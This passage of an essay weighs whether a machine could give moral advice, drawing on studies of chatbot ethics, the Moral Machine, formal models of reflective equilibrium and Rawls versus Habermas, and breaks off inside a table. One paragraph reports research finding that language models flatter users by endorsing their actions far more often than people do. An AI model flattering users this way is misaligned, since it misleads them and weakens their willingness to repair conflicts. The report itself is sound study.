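People now take moral problems to general chatbots, which give reasons as well as verdicts. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They asked 900 Americans to rate his advice and advice from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

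Good advice should also stay the same when someone rewords the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several language models with people. In the first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, the models showed a stronger preference than people for doing nothing when moral rules conflicted with overall benefit. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, but the human participants did not.

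Suppose you ask a model for advice on whether you should report a colleague who is stealing, and it answers no. It might also have answered no if you had asked whether you should keep quiet. It could give sensible reasons about loyalty or honesty each time, but those reasons cannot fully explain the answers, because only the wording of the question changed. Cheung and colleagues found similar biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit and traced them to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which suggests that developers could reduce them.

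Models that answer consistently may still disagree with each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models more than 10,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each model was moderately to highly consistent when asked again, but agreement between models was low. Some models must therefore have been consistently wrong, unless many of these disputes have no right answer.

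High ratings do not show which models are right, because people may prefer advice that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. Training a morality machine to get high ratings could therefore make its advice worse.

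The first two of these comparisons used models from 2024. Newer models may be more consistent, but a consistent model can still give bad advice.

### Correcting the judgments first

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes predicting what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial, instead of copying the decisions they actually make. A transplant surgeon told its authors that he was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. A machine that learned from his decision would also learn the effects of his tiredness and favouritism.

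Their method starts by asking people which features of patients should matter, then applies machine learning to judgments about cases described by those features. Because people choose the features, they should be able to recognise the reasons behind the machine's answers. Builders can also test part of the correction by giving people the missing facts when they suspect that ignorance has distorted a judgment, and seeing whether they change their minds.

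Bias is harder to correct, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. Transplant centres in the United States mostly consider medical compatibility, age, health, the quality of the organ and time on the waiting list. In surveys for the project, many people also wanted to consider a patient's number of dependents, any record of violent crime, and whether the patient's own misbehaviour caused the disease. If the builders treat the interest in criminal records as a prejudice and remove it, the machine will learn a rule closer to the one transplant centres use, but if they leave it in, a patient may be denied a kidney because of an old conviction.

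## Who takes part, and how far apart they start

The program's builders can decide a case by choosing whom to ask, before anyone has discussed a principle. For example, whether an old criminal conviction counts against a kidney patient can depend on who takes part. Badger wanted vast numbers of people to join the conversation, but he gave no rule for choosing them.

### Whom to invite

Badger's project depends on people changing their minds when they hear reasons, so it needs a smaller group than everyone alive, even though the machine would answer everyone's dilemmas. Everyone could vote, but if each of the eight billion or so people alive spoke for one minute in turn, the speeches would take more than 15,000 years.

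A random sample is small enough to hold a discussion. If the builders drew 1,000 people by lot from the whole world, the share holding any given view would usually be within about three percentage points of the worldwide share, and no government or church would have picked the members. This accuracy depends on the people drawn agreeing to come, since those who refuse may differ from those who accept. The sample could also miss small groups, as a people who make up one in a thousand of the world's population would have a 37% chance of getting no member.

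The builders could instead invite the people whom the decisions affect. Someone who has waited for a kidney knows things about waiting that a healthy person may not think of, but also has a stake in the answer. A deeper problem, which the political philosopher Robert Goodin described in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), is that who is affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can list its members beforehand. Including everyone who might be affected would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything, so the builders of a program that answers every dilemma would again have to invite the whole world.

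Experts know the standard arguments and replies, and they quickly notice when two people use a word in different senses. But they are not representative of humanity. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Of these, 1,004 worked in the United States and 1,365 were men. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it.

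In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue that neither ethicists nor engineers should decide alone how driverless cars behave, because people who dislike the rules will refuse to buy the cars. That is a good reason to consult the public, but it doesn't show that the rules people accept are right.

A random sample is probably the best core for Badger's conversation. The builders could add seats for small groups that the draw would miss, and could call experts and people with direct experience as non-voting witnesses. The members would then hear what the experts know without having to adopt their conclusions.

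### Those who cannot speak

Babies, animals and future people would need somebody to speak for them, and the builders would have to decide which beings deserve a spokesperson. In the philosophers' survey, 89% accepted or leaned towards the view that some cats are conscious. The figure was 84% for newborn babies, 65% for fish, 35% for flies and 24% for worms. Badger's second principle covers the suffering of other beings, so the members would have to discuss whether fish can suffer, but they may never do so if the builders leave fish out at the start.

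Giving each being a vote would not work, because fish far outnumber people, and future people may outnumber the living. It seems better to let spokespeople raise objections that the members must answer. The principles would then determine how much weight a fish's interests deserve.

Spokespeople can also be wrong, and the people or animals they represent cannot correct them. The builders can partly check claims about children by asking adults about the treatment they had when they were young. For animals, researchers can watch which food or flooring the animals choose. Nobody can check claims about what future people will want, so the best protection for them is probably a rule that lets later generations revise the list.

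### Henry Back's fighter

In a reply to Badger in Philosophy Now, Henry Back called trolley cases worn out and absurd, and suggested talking to someone with a real injury. His example is an ISIS fighter in Syria whose family was killed by British aircraft and who is responsible for beheading an innocent British bystander. Back considers the fighter's moral reasons "totally understandable and justified", then asks whether the fighter is wrong.

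The fighter is at least partly wrong. The loss of his family explains why he wants revenge, but the bystander did not fly the aircraft. If being British makes the bystander a fair target, the pilots could say that being Syrian made the fighter's family fair targets too. Someone in the conversation could give him this as a reason to change his mind. But anyone who condemns the beheading because the victim was innocent also has to explain why it was acceptable to kill the fighter's family. They might answer that the pilots did not aim at the family, though the fighter might reasonably question how much difference that makes to the dead.

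Leaving out people with grievances like his would make agreement easier to reach but less valuable. They may be the most likely to resist the result by force, which is one of the ways Badger feared the project could end. Badger's rule for moral argument allows persuasion but not coercion, and the builders could apply the same rule to membership. They would exclude people who threaten other members, but nobody for what they believe or have suffered.

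A fighter who is still killing hostages would fail this test, although someone he trusts could argue his case. The bystander's relatives should not have to sit in a room with him, and could exchange written statements instead. The builders would also have to apply the rule to the officials who ordered the bombing, or the fighter would have good reason to think his enemies were running the conversation.

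The two sides may even keep fighting because of a value they share. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) counts avenging a relative's death as one way of helping one's family, and cites earlier research in which 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate. The bystander's brother could appeal to the same value to justify killing the fighter. The two men would then agree on the principle, but each would still want revenge on the other's side.

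### What people say before they talk

The Moral Machine is a website that shows users a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and users click the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 such choices. The accidents vary in nine ways, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the victims and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues collected nearly 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

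Users most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Nearly half a million users gave details about themselves. When Awad and colleagues divided them by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion, both groups leaned the same way on all nine factors.

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The clusters differ mainly in how strongly people hold a preference. Respondents in Eastern countries had a weaker preference for saving the young, and those in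 Southern countries had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger one for saving women.

The statistical method sorts countries into groups however similar they are, so the existence of clusters proves little by itself. But these clusters follow cultural and geographical ties, and they reappeared among users who looked only at the pictures. Users from countries with more economic inequality also treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. This fits J. L. Mackie's point that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way around.

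These users found the website themselves, so they are not a random sample. Awad and colleagues think they resemble internet users interested in driverless cars. Back could add that the victims were strangers. The experiment did not vary whether a victim was related to the user, and Awad and colleagues accept that people's preferences may change once cars kill real, identifiable people.

The website also made users choose between the groups. In 2017, a German ethics commission had proposed that driverless cars should never select victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues thought this clashed with the public's strong preference for saving the young. However, an experiment by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, described in Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, added the option of treating both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women,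 87.7% saved the women, but most chose equal treatment when it was available.

So the public and the German experts may be closer than the website suggested. The website's makers replied that Bigman and Gray had worded the equality option too attractively, and a less positive wording did make it less popular on half of the questions. People who want equality may also disagree about what it requires. A car that treats two groups equally still has to hit one of them, and it could either stay on course or choose at random.

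The same website offered three traditional trolley cases. Switch is the choice Badger gave his students, and Footbridge is the one about pushing a large man off a bridge. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the one person's body stops it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

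On average across the 42 countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country, although people in China and Japan were much less willing than Americans to sacrifice anyone. The shared order shows agreement about which sacrifices are worse, but a program also has to determine which are acceptable. Two people can agree that pushing someone is worse than pulling a lever even if one would do both and the other would do neither.

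The figure for Footbridge is surprisingly high, given that most earlier studies found that people would refuse to push. The sample may explain some of this. Of the about 20,000 participants who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations find this kind of sacrifice more acceptable.

Philosophers answered questions about two of the same cases in the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, but they could also give other answers, such as "undecided". The last row of this table leaves those answers out.

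| Who answered | Switch: divert | Footbridge: push |
|---|---|---|
| Website users, average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% |
| Philosophers, all answers | 63% | 22% |
| Philosophers who chose one of the two actions | 83% | 28% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the website, though still a rough one. Philosophers and website users answered almost alike about the lever but very differently about the push. If the builders settled Footbridge by majority vote, these website users and the philosophers would reach opposite verdicts.

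When Bourget and Chalmers asked the philosophers which approach to ethics they accepted or leaned towards, 37% chose virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, and some chose more than one. No theory had a majority, yet almost two-thirds would divert the trolley. People can evidently reach the same verdict from different theories. This may help the program's builders agree on particular cases, but it will not give them a principle for deciding new ones. A third of the philosophers also favoured moral particularism, so they doubted that morality depends on principles.

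### The same values in a different order

Curry and colleagues looked for agreement at the level of general rules. They searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the different regions of the world, for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
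- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

Of the 962 such judgments, 961 were that the behaviour was good. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. But seven other passages about the Chuuk record approval of respecting property.

This is impressive, but the evidence is much thinner for some rules than for others. The reports mentioned respect for property as a moral value in 54 of the 60 societies, and fair division in only nine. The anthropologists were not looking for these seven values, so the absence of one from the reports does not mean that the society rejects it. But the test was also generous, because a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval.

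The list also leaves out a good deal of morality. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that hitting someone without permission is probably wrong in every community. Badger's top two principles are missing too. Nothing on the list protects a person's large-scale concept of the good, and a duty to defer to superiors could easily conflict with that concept. Helping one's family and group is also much narrower than reducing suffering wherever it occurs. Curry and colleagues did not look for Badger's principles, so the study does not show that people reject them.

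Even a complete list of values would not settle how to rank them. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse, but they could not measure this from their records. Suppose Tom discovers that his brother has stolen grain from the village store. In a society that puts the group first, Tom should report him, while in one that puts family first, Tom should keep quiet. The two societies could agree on all seven values, and on the order of the other five, and still give Tom opposite advice.

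Two villagers who disagree about what Tom should do may not be disagreeing about the ranking at all. Their dispute could be of four kinds:

- **Facts.** One of them thinks the brother took the grain, and the other thinks the storekeeper gave it to him.
- **Meaning.** They agree that he took one sack in a famine, after putting in three, but not on whether this was stealing.
- **Ranking.** They both call it stealing, but one puts family above the group.
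- **The case.** They both put the group first, but the village hangs thieves, and one of them cannot accept that Tom should send his brother to be hanged.

The builders need to know which kind of dispute they have, because each needs a different response. A witness might settle a dispute about what happened, but couldn't tell the villagers whether family matters more than the group. The dispute about hanging might lead one of them to change the ranking or add an exception. A simple way to identify the dispute is to ask both people, in order, what happened, whether it was stealing, which value comes first, and what Tom should do. The first question they answer differently is the place to start.

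People can agree on a list of principles and still disagree about what the principles mean. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies differed greatly over who could own what, and that some let people own other people. A slave owner and an abolitionist might both say that they respect property. Badger and his students had a smaller dispute of this kind, over whether minimising suffering includes not causing it.

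The Moral Machine showed users exactly who would die, so they couldn't disagree about the facts. Real disagreements are likely to be harder to resolve than the ones it recorded, because people in the fighter's position and people in the pilots' position would probably also disagree about what happened.

The website's users did not have to discuss their choices before making them. A user who would push the man might change their mind after hearing a good objection, or might persuade the objector. The percentages measure how far apart people start, and discussion could narrow or widen that gap.

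The philosophers are a partial exception, because argument is their job. Among people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, Bourget and Chalmers found that support for most views had shifted by less than two percentage points. Individuals may still have changed their opinions, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Many of these philosophers had also heard the main arguments long before 2009, whereas the Princeton students whose views changed were taking an introductory course.

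## Whether careful reflection leads people to the same principles

Most people hold some moral views that conflict. You might believe that nobody may kill one person to save five, and still think it right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people to one. If everyone found such conflicts in their own views and thought them through, each person's views would become more consistent, and Badger's builders could hope that different people's views would also become more alike.

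Careful moral thinking aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. You reach it by adjusting your principles and your judgements about cases to each other until they fit together. If careful people all ended up with the same principles, the builders could program those.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), though he was writing about logic. He thought people justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows their rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, people drop whichever they are more willing to give up. A gambler who has seen red come up six times may feel sure that black is due, but he should drop that inference if he isn't willing to give up the laws of probability. Goodman admitted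 that this is circular, but thought that rules and inferences needed no justification beyond their agreement with each other.

Rawls had suggested a similar method for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He proposed starting from the judgements of informed, reasonable and sympathetic people, and looking for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to those same judgements. Anderson and Anderson's programs later derived principles from ethicists' verdicts in a similar way. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" and stressed that people can revise their judgements as well as the principles.

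The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls wanted the method to start from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The groggy transplant surgeon would fail this test. But someone who passes can still be badly wrong, so the test removes only some errors.

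Rawls also distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, you look for principles that match your existing judgements, and only correct a few irregularities. In the wide version, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about related subjects such as psychology. You may change any of your judgements as a result. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so in practice people compare a few.

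Norman Daniels, the American philosopher who did most to develop the wide version, added that these background theories need some independent support. Suppose you defend your verdict on the trolley problem with a theory that killing is worse than letting die. If your only reason for believing the theory is that verdict, the theory gives the verdict no extra support. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels says you have reached the best equilibrium when you are no longer inclined to revise any part of it. That tells one person when to stop revising, but the program's builders would need to know whether other people had reached the same principles.

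### One person's result and everyone's

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath separated two questions in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). One is whether a single person, starting from a given set of views, can reach only one equilibrium. The other is whether people who start from different views reach the same one. If one person could reach either of two equilibria, two people with identical starting views could reach different ones. Reflection can therefore guarantee agreement only if each person can reach just one equilibrium and that equilibrium is the same for everyone.

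Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium, but declined to speculate. Many of his critics thought there would be more than one, and that this counted against the method. As Kelly and McGrath describe it, the objection rests on the thought that a good method should lead rational people who follow it faultlessly to the same conclusions. A course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), points out that philosophers use the term for a state, a method and a theory of what justifies moral beliefs. The objection is most damaging to the theory, because if opposite conclusions can both be in equilibrium, being in equilibrium seems a weak reason to believe either.

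Careful reflection may not lead everyone to the same principles. If Gibbard's imagined Caligula starts by judging that other people's suffering is good, he can reach reflective equilibrium at once by adopting a principle that fits that judgment. Wide reflective equilibrium would require him to consider the arguments against his view, but not to accept them.

Kelly and McGrath considered letting people start only from judgements they are justified in holding. This would exclude Caligula's judgements, but someone would have to decide, before the reflection started, which judgements are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of the method mostly reject this restriction, because they think people are supposed to work out what is justified by reflecting.

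### Giving a set of views a score

For decades, both sides argued about convergence without a version of the method precise enough to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied one that a computer can run. Each topic consists of a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. Their theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as principles. The computer gives each combination of commitments and theory a score, Z:

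Z = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

The weights a, s and f add up to 1, and each of the three measures has a maximum of 1:

- **Account** is how well the theory matches the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and falls by less when the theory implies something the person has not accepted.
- **Systematicity** is higher when a few principles imply many sentences.
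- **Faithfulness** falls when the person denies or drops a commitment they started with. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The program finds the theory that scores highest with the current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. It always stops, because the score never falls and there is a finite number of combinations of theory and commitments. The result is a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

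Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert the trolley so that one worker dies instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

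Someone starts by accepting the first three. Sentence 4 would make a neat principle, since it implies sentences 1 and 3, but it also implies that sentence 2 is false. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues' formulas then give these scores:

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
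| Adopt 4 as the principle, keep the three judgements | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Then accept 4 as a commitment and reverse the judgement about the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Reject 4 and treat 1, 2 and 3 as separate principles | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

The program adopts sentence 4 and then decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Thomson reached the same view in 2008, and the four sentences come from a reconstruction of her article. But her argument was about what you may impose on other people. The program changes its verdict because one principle is tidier than three, which seems a poor reason to let four more people die.

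The result also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, keeping all three judgements would score 0.988 and reversing the one about the switch would score only 0.975, so the program would pull the lever. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights or let them vary with the topic or the person. If people choose their own weights, two people who start with identical judgements can reflect without error and still disagree about the trolley. Freivogel chose his weights because they often produced full equilibria, but that does not make them the right weights for ethics.

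Even with fixed weights, one person can reach different principles from the same starting point. Beisbart and colleagues describe a starting point with five commitments that two rival principles fit equally well. The program chooses between the two principles at random.

### Thousands of random starting points

Freivogel then ran the method on 13,000 topics he had generated, each with seven sentences, their negations and five to eight random arguments. He gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one, regardless of how the program broke ties.

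Pairs of starting points converged much less often. In 2,444 topics, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in 648 of those topics (27%). With four other sets of weights, the share ranged from 15% to 34%.

Freivogel thinks requiring identical results is too demanding, so he also measured the share of pairs of positions that were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction. This share rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. But part of the rise came from simulated people removing contradictions from their own views rather than moving closer together. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves and were therefore incompatible with every other position, whereas full equilibria are always consistent.

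Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. This happened when only clumsy theories could cover both people's commitments, so each person chose a neater theory and the two theories conflicted.

In another experiment, Freivogel took 30 topics and started from every set of commitments that did not contain both a sentence and its negation (2,186 sets per topic). In the median topic, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, and the median number of different end points was 22. This suggests that there are far fewer end points than starting points, though critics had worried that there might be as many.

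It is unclear how far this result would apply to other versions of the method. A theory with a single principle gets the highest score for systematicity however little it implies, and seven sentences and their negations allow only 14 single principles. That alone may account for much of the reduction. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) acknowledge shortcomings in this measure. They also found that the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusions about how well the method performs.

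The random sentences are not about anything, so none of them can seem obviously true to everyone. Real people start with much more in common. Curry and colleagues found almost no exceptions to the approval of helping family or returning favours, and Freivogel found that people who start closer together tend to finish closer together. But real moral topics involve many more sentences. Freivogel mentions one philosopher's detailed application of the method with more than 100 sentences, which would allow more than 10^47 possible positions and many more ties.

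The simulated people also never learn each other's conclusions. A real person who learned that a careful friend had reached the opposite view might look for a mistake or ask for the friend's reasons. The simulation doesn't cover what real groups do when they talk.

### Ten people who never meet

Beisbart and colleagues' program has the whole topic in front of it from the start. People usually meet moral problems one at a time, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a simulation in which this matters. They describe each case by its answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. For an invented example about sacrificing one person to save several, the questions could be:

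- Will more people live?
- Is the death only a side effect?
- Can you do it without touching the victim?
- Does the victim consent?

Pulling the lever in the ordinary trolley case is YYYN. In Loop, where the worker's body stops the trolley, it is YNYN.

A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of answers that may differ from the central case. If the central case is YYYY and the tolerance is 0.25, you accept any case that differs in at most one of its four answers. You therefore accept the ordinary lever but not Loop.

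With n questions there are 2^n cases, and any of them can be the central one. The tolerance can range from one differing answer to n − 1, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter leave out the trivial rules that accept every case or none. That gives (n − 1) × 2^n possible equilibria, or 48 for the four questions above and 128 for the five they used. If all 128 were equally likely, two people would agree by chance less than 1% of the time.

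Some cases come with an intuition that you should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with your rule, you can drop the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or change the central case. Suppose you start with YYYY and feel that diverting the trolley is acceptable in Loop. Changing one answer in your central case is enough to let Loop in, but you could change either the fourth answer or the second:

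| Case | Starting rule (YYYY) | Change the fourth answer (YYYN) | Change the second answer (YNYY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lever (YYYN) | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Loop (YNYN) | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Pushing a volunteer off the bridge (YNNY) | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Both changes follow the method, but they lead to opposite verdicts on the lever and the volunteer. The order of the cases also matters, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter do not let their simulated people reverse earlier decisions. A person who accepted the ordinary lever before reaching Loop could not change that answer.

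Each simulation included ten of these people and counted how many different equilibria they reached. When they had little in common, the average was close to ten. They agreed much more when they started from the same rule, but even then they tended to drift apart. They drifted further when they had more intuitions, because every conflict was another chance to choose differently. People who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than people who usually changed their central case, because they had fewer options, but some in the first group became so strict that they accepted no cases.

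The ten came close to full agreement only when they shared five things at once:

- the starting rule
- their habits for resolving conflicts
- a ranking of which features matter most
- the proportion of cases about which they had intuitions
- the order in which they considered the cases

Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share all of these. They also tried organising everyone's intuitions around one essential feature, so that people felt inclined to accept a case only if it had that feature. This helped when people had intuitions about 2% of cases, but the benefit disappeared above 10%. Five questions allow 32 cases, so if each appears once, 2% is less than one case, which leaves people almost nothing to reflect on.

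Most of the disagreements were also too large to count as near misses. Baumgaertner and Lassiter checked whether people's final rules had the same tolerance and central cases that differed in at most two of the five answers, and usually they did not.

They say they simplified the method in ways that favour its success, and that real people should therefore find agreement harder. I accept this for one person reaching an equilibrium, but not for several people reaching the same one. The ban on reversing decisions guarantees that everyone finishes, but it also makes an early accidental choice permanent, whereas a real person can reconsider. Freivogel's program allows reversals and chooses randomly only when there is a tie, which may be why most of his starting points led to a single result.

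The builders could get more agreement by specifying more of the method, such as the weights, the order of the cases and how to resolve conflicts. But these choices would influence the principles, even though they look purely procedural. Badger's students worked through his cases under the same rules, which could explain some of their agreement. To find out, Badger could give two classes the same cases in opposite orders and see whether they rank the principles differently.

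### Several answers, but not any answer

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium supports pluralism, the view that people can be justified in holding different and even conflicting moral positions. He denies that this means every position is justified. His simulations partly support him, since hundreds of starting points led to a couple of dozen end points. Someone in equilibrium also cannot choose each verdict separately. In his trolley example, someone who accepts sentence 4 cannot also pull the lever.

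The charge is harder to answer for individual verdicts. In all 30 topics, every sentence appeared in at least one end point and its negation in another, so reflection left every answer open to at least one simulated person. But it narrowed the options for almost all of them, since only 8 of 30,879 starting points led to end points that between them included every sentence and its negation.

Freivogel replies that people who discover such large differences should doubt whether they are all in equilibrium, and should reconsider. That is good advice, but his simulations cannot show that it works, because the simulated people never learn about one another. Reconsidering could lead people to agree, or it could give each of them better arguments for the view they already had.

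Caligula also remains a problem for pluralism. If he is justified in his cruelty because it fits his other views, then a method can rule out many views and still allow far too much. I find it much more believable that he is not justified, but then careful reflection is not enough to justify a set of principles.

Two friends can accept pluralism more easily than the builders can, because friends can respect each other's reasons and still disagree about the switch, while Badger's machine has to return one answer. If careful people end up with 22 different constitutions, the builders need something other than reflection to choose between them. Rawls later hoped that people with different moral outlooks could share a few political principles, which would require less agreement than the machine does.

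The builders could still use the method to find out which verdicts they should be confident in. They could apply it many times to one participant's judgements, varying the weights and the order of the cases. If the answer about the footbridge stayed the same while the answer about the switch kept changing, the participant's judgements would support the first much better than the second. The builders should then not program an answer about the switch as if careful reflection had settled it.

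## Choosing principles in a group

Careful people who reflect alone can settle on different sets of principles, so the builders could bring them together to choose one set. Rawls and Habermas each proposed a well-known design for such a meeting. In Rawls's, the participants choose without knowing who they will be when the principles take effect. Habermas's lets them know who they are and requires them to persuade each other with reasons.

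### Hiding who you are, or arguing as yourself

Rawls called his device the veil of ignorance. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what the choosers behind it do not know, including their own and everyone else's social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities and education. If you don't know whether you are rich, you cannot pick principles that favour the rich. Even selfish choosers have to look after everyone because they could turn out to be anyone, much as a child cutting a cake has reason to cut it evenly when another child takes the first piece.

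Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to everyone and bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The requirement about the worst-off is called the difference principle.

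The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar device in 1953, but he expected the choosers to maximise average wellbeing. If you are equally likely to be anyone, your expected wellbeing is the average. Rawls replied that the choosers have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that they should not gamble on a choice that affects their whole lives.

This dispute affects the trolley problem. If the six people on the tracks had to agree on a rule before learning where each would stand, Harsanyi's chooser would have five chances in six of being on the main track, and so would want the trolley diverted. But the same reasoning would lead that chooser to favour pushing the man off the bridge and letting the surgeon operate. Making the worst outcome as good as possible does not help in any of these cases, because somebody dies either way. Rawls designed his principles for social institutions,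 not for rescues, and his principle about basic liberties might well rule out the surgery. The builders therefore have to decide how the choosers should treat risk before the veil can give them an answer.

Habermas set out his alternative, discourse ethics, in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). He held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion. Anyone able to speak may join the discussion, question any claim, make new ones and express their own needs, and nobody may use coercion to prevent this.

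His objection to Rawls is that a philosopher decides alone what the choosers may know and then works out what they would say. Choosers who have lost everything that distinguishes them have nothing to disagree about, so one chooser would be enough. Suppose the builders need a rule about patients who refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons. A philosopher without religious beliefs might imagine the refusal as a very strong preference, like a fear of needles. A believer in the group could explain why that is wrong, and the believer could also learn from a nurse who has watched a patient die after refusing blood.

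Rawls's defenders can reply that real discussions also contain confident speakers, people with money at stake and limited time. Habermas's standard is what people could accept in a discussion that is open to everyone and free of pressure. No such discussion has ever been held, so his test is also partly a thought experiment, although some real meetings come closer to that standard than others. In his 1995 *Reply to Habermas*, Rawls added that ordinary citizens, arguing with each other in public, have to judge whether his principles are acceptable.

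The American philosopher Michael Sandel made the best-known version of the communitarian objection in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), arguing that some loyalties and beliefs are part of who a person is. Rawls replied that people can reason as if they did not know their religion and still believe it is part of who they are, much as an actor can play Macbeth without being him.

That is a good answer to Sandel's point about identity, but it leaves a practical problem. Behind the veil, a devout woman could agree to a principle that treats all religions equally, then remember afterwards that she believes one of them is true. She may see no reason to keep an agreement she made while ignoring what she considers the most important truth. The builders would need evidence that people still accept their chosen principles once the veil is lifted.

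### Dividing income in groups of five

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tested a version of the veil in a laboratory and added the discussion that Habermas wanted. They point out that Rawls and Harsanyi each tried to work out alone what a group would decide and reached different answers. They argue that a single thinker may be unable to predict the give and take among people with different lives.

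They recruited students in groups of five at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. In the basic version, each student read about four principles for distributing income, took a test on them and practised applying them for small sums of money. The group then discussed which principle to adopt. If all five agreed by secret ballot, the experimenters used that principle to select a distribution, assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

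The students practised on a problem like this one. Each row gives the yearly incomes of five classes, and the last column assumes that the classes are the same size:

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
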